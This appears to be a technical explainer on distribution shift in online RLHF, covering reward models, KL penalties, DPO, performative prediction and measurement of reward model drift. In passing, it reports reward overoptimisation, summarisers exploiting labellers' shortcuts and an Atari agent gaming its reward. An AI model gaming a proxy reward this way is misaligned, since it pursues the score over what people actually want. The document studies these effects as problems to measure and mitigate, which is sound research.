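# Distribution shift in online RLHF from the coupling of reward learning and policy optimisation

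## How online RLHF alternates between a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on goals that are easier to recognise in a result than to write down. People compare samples of a system's output, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system, called the policy, trains against the reward model's scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy, and note that developers in practice repeat these steps or run them at the same time. When the steps repeat, the policy's output becomes training data for the reward model, whose scores then shape the policy's next output.

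The policy is the model being trained. For a language model, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a single number as a proxy for human judgement.

The loop in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project on simulated robots and Atari games. An agent acted, people compared video clips one to two seconds long, and a neural network that predicted those comparisons supplied the reward, with all three processes running at the same time. Others had tried the idea on small control problems, but the 2017 work made it practical for deep networks. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning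 Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, training it to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. By 2023 the loop was routine in industry. *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its chat models from that year, describes more than a million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five successive RLHF versions of the model.

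### One prompt through one round

At the start of round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ samples two responses to a prompt such as "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a six-year-old." Response A is two plain sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air, while response B is a correct paragraph on scattering that mentions wavelengths. A labeller picks A. The triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of prompt, winning response and losing response then goes into the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with thousands of others.

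Labelling procedures vary. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses at a time, to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses. Meta's annotators wrote the prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and rated how much better their choice was.

Choices between texts are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own picks among four responses, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A reward model therefore has to predict a probability of being chosen. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

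$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by 1 point the model predicts that labellers pick A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

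$$\mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model had given the opposite choice, so a confident, correct prediction barely changes the scores. If 73 in 100 labellers pick A, the loss is lowest when A leads by about 1. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so it sets no limit on the lead. One remedy is to stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues make only one pass through the comparisons, as does *Llama 2*, because longer training overfits.

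The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to the sky prompt would not change the loss, so the comparisons alone cannot determine whether a 5 on one prompt is better than a 3 on another. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by normalising the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model.

Practitioners also adjust the formula. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. *Llama 2* adds a margin to the loss to push the scores further apart for pairs with a clear winner. Its final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had rated "significantly better" and on 54.7% of those they had found nearly equal. This is roughly what one would expect from the Bradley–Terry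 curve, and it means that the reward model agrees with annotators only slightly more often than chance when two responses are similar.

Now the policy trains. Its objective for the round is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward model just fitted and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a fixed starting model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy puts its probability where the reference policy put little. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that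 departure.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the responses varied and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the KL only loosely, since runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ automatically, by at most 2% per update.

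The optimiser is most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy in small, capped steps. Meta used a simpler procedure up to the fourth version of its model. It sampled many responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on those responses. At first, each version learned only from samples of the version before it. *Llama 2* reports that the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems and that bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, but it gives no figures. Training by either method yields a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$, which answers the sky prompt in round $t+1$, and its two responses go to the labeller.

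### The policy that a round aims for

The policy objective has an exact solution, which explains a good deal about how $\beta$ works. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Fix a prompt and write the objective as one average, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))\,]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

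$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised.

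Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers to the sky prompt, that the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.70, and that the reward model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.20 |

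The odds of A against B start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ this factor is 2.7, which equals the odds that a labeller prefers A. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000, which turns a mild preference into a near certainty. Training multiplies errors in the same way. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the odds of that response rise by a factor of 148 at $\beta=0.1$. This is a realistic setting, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for summarisation, although the effect of any given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward.

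Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so they train towards $\pi^*$ with PPO or a similar method and stop short of it. The formula for $\pi^*$ depends on the current reward model and the fixed reference policy, but not on $\pi_t$. If training reached the optimum in every round, earlier policies would therefore influence the next one only through the comparisons they supplied to the reward model.

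The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the row for $\beta=0.5$, A's probability went from 0.30 to 0.76 and B's from 0.70 to 0.24. Half the logarithm of each ratio is 0.46 and −0.54, and the difference is the original reward gap of 1. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and drops out. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the whole preference loss can do without a separate reward model. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, and let the policy itself supply the score of a response:

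$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces $r$ with $s_\theta$ in the Bradley–Terry loss and minimises the resulting $\mathcal{L}(s_\theta;\mathcal{D})$ over $\theta$. One network is then both the policy and, through its log-ratios, the reward model. Training it is an ordinary classification problem.

The equivalence between a reward function and its optimal policy is exact, but RLHF and DPO training can still produce different policies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small counterexample. The reference policy gives two answers a probability of one half each and a third answer zero, and the data contain only the judgement that the first beats the second. RLHF ends with all its probability on the first answer; the third stays at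 zero because the closed form multiplies by the reference probability. The DPO loss depends only on the labelled pair, so it reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, however much of that probability has moved to the third answer. The paper also cites a dialogue experiment in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest ties. This is a single comparison judged by a model, and the counterexample is the better reason for caution because it shows that DPO depends heavily on which responses the dataset covers.

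### Offline, frozen and refitted

Offline RLHF trains on a fixed preference dataset. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference policy generates pairs of responses, people label them, and the policy then trains on those pairs without generating new ones.

A second arrangement is online RLHF with a frozen reward model. The policy keeps generating responses throughout training, as PPO requires, and the reward model scores each one, but labelling has stopped and the reward model's parameters no longer change. Terminology for this arrangement varies. Ziegler and colleagues call it offline, referring to the collection of human data, while Zeng and colleagues focus on the policy and stress its online generations.

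In online RLHF with refitting, labellers label new responses from the policy, and the reward model is retrained on those labels before policy training continues. "Online RLHF" without a qualifier means this arrangement, which is also called "iterative RLHF". The policy can change the reward model only in this arrangement, although a frozen reward model still changes the policy.

How often the reward model is retrained varies widely. Ziegler and colleagues trained it once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it, each time putting a new output layer on the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. They collected three quarters of the labels planned for the reinforcement learning phase in its first half. At Meta, each round consisted of new batches of annotations and a new model version.

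The benefit of refitting the reward model depends on the task. In summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with a refitted reward model to the one trained with a frozen reward model 71% of the time, and the latter often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the style tasks, with 5,000 comparisons for each version, Ziegler and colleagues found almost no difference (50 to 50 for positive sentiment, 48 to 52 for vivid description). The 71% figure should be treated with some caution, because the final judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves suspect that the summarisers exploited labellers' shortcuts. The Atari experiments do not have that weakness, since the game score is the true reward. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the start, results were poor, and in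 Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

### Leaders, followers and bilevel problems

Some decisions have to take other people's reactions into account. Suppose a city wants to raise as much revenue as it can from a bridge toll. Without a toll, 10,000 drivers cross each day, and each euro charged sends 1,000 of them to another route. Each driver chooses the route that is best for them, given the travel time and the toll. The city's problem contains the drivers' problem, because its revenue depends on which routes they choose.

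That makes the city's task a bilevel problem. At the upper level, the city is the leader and optimises the toll, anticipating how drivers will respond. At the lower level, the drivers are the follower and choose their routes, taking the toll as given.

If the city does not anticipate how drivers will respond, it misjudges how a higher toll affects revenue. At a toll of €2, it counts 8,000 crossings and collects €16,000. Treating the 8,000 as fixed, it expects €64,000 from a toll of €8, but only 2,000 drivers would still cross, so it would again collect €16,000. A leader works with the whole expression, toll × (10,000 − 1,000 × toll), and finds that the best toll is €5, with revenue of €25,000. At €2, the city estimates that revenue rises at a rate of €8,000 per extra euro of toll. The true rate is €6,000, because the higher toll also drives some traffic away, which loses €2,000 per extra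 euro. Recounting the cars after every change keeps the traffic figure up to date, but the city's calculation still leaves out this kind of loss.

Online RLHF can alternate between refitting the reward model on new responses and training the policy. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead formulates online RLHF as a bilevel problem, with reward learning at the upper level and policy training at the lower.

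## Why each update makes the other out of date

Ding and colleagues justify their bilevel formulation by citing "distribution shift", a term with two meanings in the online RLHF literature. It can mean that the reward model scores responses unlike those it learned from, a problem that fresh labels solve. It can also mean that each training step treats the preference data as fixed, although the step itself will change which data come next. Fresh labels don't solve this second problem, which requires a different objective or a more flexible reward model.

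### The stale reward model

Suppose a team fits a reward model to comparisons between responses from a policy $\pi_1$ and then trains the policy against it for a few thousand steps. The resulting policy $\pi_2$ writes different responses, and the reward model that scores them is now stale. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this costs. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(r)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs that $\pi$ generates. Let $r^\circ$ be the reward model with the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi_1$, and $r^*$ the one from the same family with the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi_2$. By definition,

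$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_2}(r^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi_2}(r^*).$$

The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, which typically happens only at the first training step. More labels on the old responses bring the fitted model closer to $r^\circ$, which is the wrong target, so the gap remains even with unlimited data. The error carries over into the policy's gradient, and the policy may miss the optimum however long it trains. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed, and the model family does not contain that rule.

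The usual symptom in RLHF is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the strength of human preference it is meant to estimate (the true reward) stalls or falls.

The form of the shift is also known, because the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a reward model trains on reference data, but its errors are weighted by these exponential factors. The responses the model scores highest get the largest weights, and these include the ones it overrates.

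A reward model can become out of date even if the policy never produces a new kind of response. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become closer in quality, and Meta found that reward models are less reliable when comparing responses of similar quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) concludes that an evaluator trained on earlier responses may give weaker signals on current ones.

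The direct remedy is to sample from the current policy and ask people to compare its outputs. Ackermann and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive to do often, so they reweight the old comparisons instead. Both methods are meant to estimate $r^*$.

### The omitted dependence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object to something else. The policy that supplies the comparisons came from training on a reward, so the comparisons are themselves a function of the reward parameters. Leaving this out, they argue, gives an "incorrect objective". To see what is missing, let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters, $\pi_\phi$ the policy that results from training against $r_\phi$, and $\mathcal{L}(\phi,\pi)$ the loss on pairs from $\pi$. A small change in $\phi$ then affects the loss in two ways:

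$$\frac{d}{d\phi}\,\mathcal{L}(\phi,\pi_\phi) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{the scores change}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi_\phi}{d\phi}}_{\text{the pairs change}}.$$

Ordinary refitting uses only the first term, no matter how recent the pairs are. This is the same mistake the city made when it only recounted the cars after each toll change.

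The policy's update can likewise ignore the policy's effect on the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that a loop can retrain its reward model on the current policy's responses and still omit the steering term, the part of the policy's gradient that comes from this effect.

Recent work still does not separate the two problems. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refers to both the shift "induced by iterative data collection" and ignored statistical dependencies, and calls distribution shift in iterative RLHF "largely unaddressed". That description is fair for the omitted dependence but much less so for staleness, which Christiano and colleagues were already countering in 2017 by collecting comparisons throughout training.

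Calling a method "bilevel" does not show which problem it addresses either. In the bilevel problem in *DynamicRubric*, the policy of round $t$ maximises scores from the evaluator that is best for responses from the policy of round $t-1$. The evaluator is updated each round, but it does not depend on the policy of round $t$, so the optimisation does not account for that policy's effect on it.

### When the choice of data matters

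Neither problem arises if a single setting of the reward model's parameters gets the gap between rewards right for every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, which happens when the gap between the two scores equals the gap between the true rewards. The total loss averages over pairs, weighting each by how often the policy produces it. Parameters that get every gap right minimise every term of this average, so changing the weights cannot move the minimum.

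A reward model is well-specified if its parameters can represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited labels on all pairs, it recovers the true reward under any data distribution, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the policy. Refitting it on a different policy's responses gives the same scores, so a policy update doesn't make the reward model out of date or change the next one.

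So the problem arises only when the reward model has limited capacity, labels are few, or the data has gaps in coverage. Real systems have all three to some degree. Ackermann and colleagues assume that, in general, the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly. On coverage, Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with infinite data.

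### A worked example with three lengths

Suppose the policy can answer the sky prompt in one, two or three sentences, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, so people like two sentences best. The reference policy writes one sentence with probability 0.60, two with 0.38 and three with 0.02, for a mean true reward of 0.36. The reward model has a single parameter $w$ and scores an answer as $w$ times its length. It can learn that longer or shorter answers are better, but not that two sentences are best. Labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each round trains the policy to its optimum, with a penalty of weight $\beta=0.2$ that is always measured from the same reference policy.

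In round one, half of all pairs contain two answers of the same length and carry no information about $w$. Another 46% compare one sentence with two, and in these labellers pick the longer answer 73% of the time. Only 4% compare a three-sentence answer with a shorter one. The loss is lowest at $w=0.66$, which is a reasonable summary of the data but implies that labellers prefer three sentences to two 66% of the time, when they actually do so 12% of the time.

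The policy then trains on that score. Each extra sentence multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{0.66/0.2}$, or about 27, and the share of three-sentence answers rises from 2% to 57%. The policy overoptimises the stale reward model, so the mean proxy reward rises from 0.93 to 1.67 while the mean true reward falls from 0.36 to −0.16.

The error shows up in fresh labels. In round two, 46% of pairs compare a two-sentence answer with a three-sentence one, and the shorter answer wins 88% of those comparisons. Refitting the reward model on only the new pairs gives $w=-1.59$, which predicts that the shorter answer wins 83% of them. It also implies that a one-sentence answer beats a two-sentence one 83% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. When the policy trains again, it puts 99.98% of its probability on one-sentence answers.

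| Pairs used to fit the reward model | $w$ | One sentence | Two | Three | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Round one | 0.66 | 2% | 41% | 57% | −0.16 |
| Round two only | −1.59 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Both rounds, equally weighted | −0.34 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| Round one, a separate score for each length | – | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |

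Pooling both rounds gives $w=-0.34$ and a mean true reward of 0.10. That is better than discarding the old pairs, but the policy is still worse than the one the team started with. More labelling would not help, because these figures are already calculated for an unlimited supply of labels.

Giving the reward model more capacity does help. With one free parameter per length, it can recover the rewards 0, 1 and −1 up to a constant from the round-one pairs. The policy then writes two sentences 99% of the time, so round two is unnecessary.

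That result requires enough labels as well as enough parameters. With only 50 labelled pairs from the reference policy, there is a 14% chance that none compares a three-sentence answer with a shorter one, in which case the network's initialisation determines the score for three sentences. If exactly one pair makes that comparison, the three-sentence answer wins 21% of the time, and the labels then set no upper limit on its score.

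### When the policy stops producing alternatives

After the refit on new pairs alone, the policy almost always writes one sentence, and only about one pair in 2,200 contains answers of different lengths. A batch of 1,000 labelled pairs would have a 63% chance of containing no such pair, so the next round of labelling will probably not reveal that the reward model is badly wrong about two-sentence answers.

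Casper and colleagues write that a reward model trained on offline data is likely to misgeneralise, but that one trained jointly with the policy is prone to "auto-induced distributional shift", in which the system changes its own input data. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and those it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy no longer generates diverse alternatives.

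The example suggests that fresh labels correct overrating more reliably than underrating. Three-sentence answers were overrated, so they became common, and labellers discovered the error by comparing them with better answers. An overrated kind of answer can still escape correction if the policy produces nothing else, since every pair then contains two answers of that kind. Two-sentence answers were underrated in the next round, so the policy stopped producing them and labellers had no new comparisons that could reveal the mistake. Old comparisons are valuable for this reason, even though they come from a policy that no longer exists.

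The optimiser partly determines how much variety remains. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's samples less diverse, an effect known as mode collapse. They think it plausible that the objective itself contributes, because it favours giving high-scoring responses a high probability over matching a training distribution. The KL penalty counteracts this loss of diversity, but in the example a penalty of ordinary strength did not prevent the collapse.

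"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes the shift from joint training as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it. The usual remedy is to collect new preference labels after a certain number of policy updates. Too short an interval wastes information in the existing labels, while too long an interval lets the policy reach responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The three-length loop uses the longest possible interval, since the policy trains to its optimum before anyone labels another response.

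### Stable points and best points

With enough labels to find the rare informative pairs, the policy in the three-length loop would not stay at one sentence. Almost all of those pairs compare one sentence with two, so the third refit on new data gives $w=1.00$. The policy then writes three sentences 89% of the time, and its mean true reward drops to −0.77. The fourth refit gives $w=-1.94$, and the policy returns to one sentence. The policy keeps alternating between short and long responses even though each reward model is the best available for the pairs it trained on.

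Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their opening example is a bank that rates an applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. They define two kinds of solution:

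$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. In online RLHF, $\theta$ can stand for the reward model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the labelled pairs from the policy trained against it. Repeatedly refitting the reward model on new data is a search for a stable model rather than an optimal one, because each refit ignores how $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$.

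Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable point and an optimum with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is +1 or −1, and heads comes up with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon\theta X$ is the forecast's influence on the coin. The forecast is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the loss is squared error. The stable value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, these are 0.25 and 0.33. For $X=+1$, the stable model forecasts 75% heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83% when the true rate is 77%. Its squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

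Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the current data better, while steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected at such a point never contradict the model, even though a better model may exist. In their account, the two solutions differ because machine-learning models usually cannot represent every relationship. In the coin example, noise alone is enough to make them differ, since the forecast can match the true probabilities exactly. Preference labels are noisy too, so steering the policy towards pairs that are easy to predict could lower the loss of even a well-specified reward model.

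The three-length example has a stable point at $w=0.19$. The policy trained on that score writes one, two or three sentences 35%, 57% and 8% of the time, and refitting the reward model on pairs from this policy returns 0.19. The reward model is not stale there, because the policy it scores is the one that supplied its data. The performative optimum, however, is at $w=0.12$, where the average loss on self-generated pairs is slightly lower (0.687 against 0.690). Refitting misses this optimum because it ignores how $w$ affects the data. The mean true reward is worse at the optimum, at 0.46 against 0.49 at the stable point, and its highest possible value is 0.50, at $w=0.23$. Accounting for the effect of $w$ on the data can therefore improve the reward model's loss without improving the policy.

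In this example, the much larger loss comes from never reaching the stable point. Near $w=0.19$, each full round of retraining makes a small deviation about 3.2 times as large and reverses its direction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

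The KL coefficient controls the last condition. With $\beta=1$ instead of 0.2, the policy responds less to a change in $w$, and each round roughly halves the deviation. The loop then settles at $w=0.46$ with a mean true reward of 0.44, which is higher than the reference policy's and far higher than any one-parameter result at $\beta=0.2$ in the table. A stronger penalty gives up some of the gain that a perfect reward model would allow, but here it makes the retraining converge.

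Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too abruptly. In that case, the omitted dependence would matter little. But this guarantee does not extend to neural reward models, because strong convexity does not hold globally for large networks, a limitation Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis.

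In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of the prediction target, such as an item's intrinsic quality, does not depend on the model. He proves that suitably regularised retraining then converges geometrically to the direction of that stable signal, even if the model's influence on the target is far larger. In RLHF, a fixed human judgement on every pair is not sufficient for such a signal, although human judgement looks like a natural source of one. In the three-length loop, labellers never change their minds, yet the best $w$ is positive for one policy's pairs and negative for another's.

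## How to measure the drift during training

At the end of a round, a team has a reward model, a policy that has moved away from that model's training data, and usually some budget for new labels. Five measurements show how much harm this drift has done, but they all concern the stale reward model. To measure the omitted dependence of the data on the reward model, the team would have to repeat the round with a slightly different reward model and compare the data from the two runs.

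### Accuracy on the current policy's pairs

The most direct check is to sample new pairs from the current policy, have people label them, and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Ackermann and colleagues define reward model accuracy this way. The same count on old held-out pairs gives the baseline.

Their demonstration is small enough to plot. It has a single prompt, each "response" is a point in a square, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network ranks pairs from the initial policy well. As the policy changes, the network's accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises at first and then falls.

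In the three-length example, excluding pairs of equal length, the round-one reward model agrees with labellers on 69% of the reference policy's pairs but only 15% of pairs from the policy trained against it. Nine in ten of the latter compare a three-sentence response with a two-sentence one, and the model scores the longer one higher while labellers usually prefer the shorter. Agreement on held-out pairs from the reference policy would stay at 69% throughout training, so it would not show this drop.

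The cost is human labelling. An accuracy near 70%, measured on 500 labels, has a standard error of 2 points. For a five-point drop to equal two standard errors, a team needs about 670 labels in each set, though it only has to label the old set once.

When the policy's responses become closer in quality, accuracy can fall even if the reward model hasn't become worse, because even a perfect reward model would agree with labellers less often. Collecting a second label on some of the pairs helps to distinguish this effect from a decline in the reward model. If each labeller independently picks the better response with probability $p$, two labellers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and no reward model can be right more often than $p$. Agreement of 64% therefore limits accuracy to about 76%, and agreement of 57% limits it to about 69%. The true limit is somewhat lower if some pairs are harder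 than others.

The same labels can be used to check calibration. Among pairs where the reward model gives one response an 80–90% chance of winning, that response should win 80–90% of the time. If accuracy falls but calibration holds, the pairs have probably just become closer in quality. In the three-length example, the reward model is badly calibrated when comparing three-sentence responses with two-sentence ones.

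Calibration does not always drift during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps using a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and compared that reward with the answer key on all 25,600 samples of each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. This was a mild test, however, because 100 steps is short and the questions had answers that a key could settle.

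### Why a fixed benchmark is a poor substitute

Fresh labels are expensive, but a public benchmark or the original validation set can be a misleading substitute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much the true reward rose when a policy trained against them. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with that rise, while accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted it much better. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), judges trained on outputs from Llama 3, Qwen3-8B or the policy itself all improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on Llama 3 or Qwen3-8B outputs did not improve the policy.

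*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which a judge compares pairs of responses newly sampled from the current policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs than verdict-only judges at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. In one reasoning judge's training run, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

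Those two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so the reversal is not evidence against reasoning itself. Distribution shift may not have caused the reversal either. Raychev and colleagues could not compute accuracy on the policies' own pairs because their stored verdicts lacked unique prompt and response identifiers. A team that wants this measurement later would need to save those identifiers from the start.

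### Proxy reward against an independent judge

Between batches of human labels, a team can score the policy's responses with a second judge that isn't used in training. If the proxy reward rises but the judge's rating does not, this suggests overoptimisation.

In the standard experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, and 10% of them were kept as a test set. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy without a KL penalty. A gold model is normally much larger than the proxy because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

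The gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, it followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. For best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL at the peak.

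Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it predicted the results at $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and lost their gains later. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

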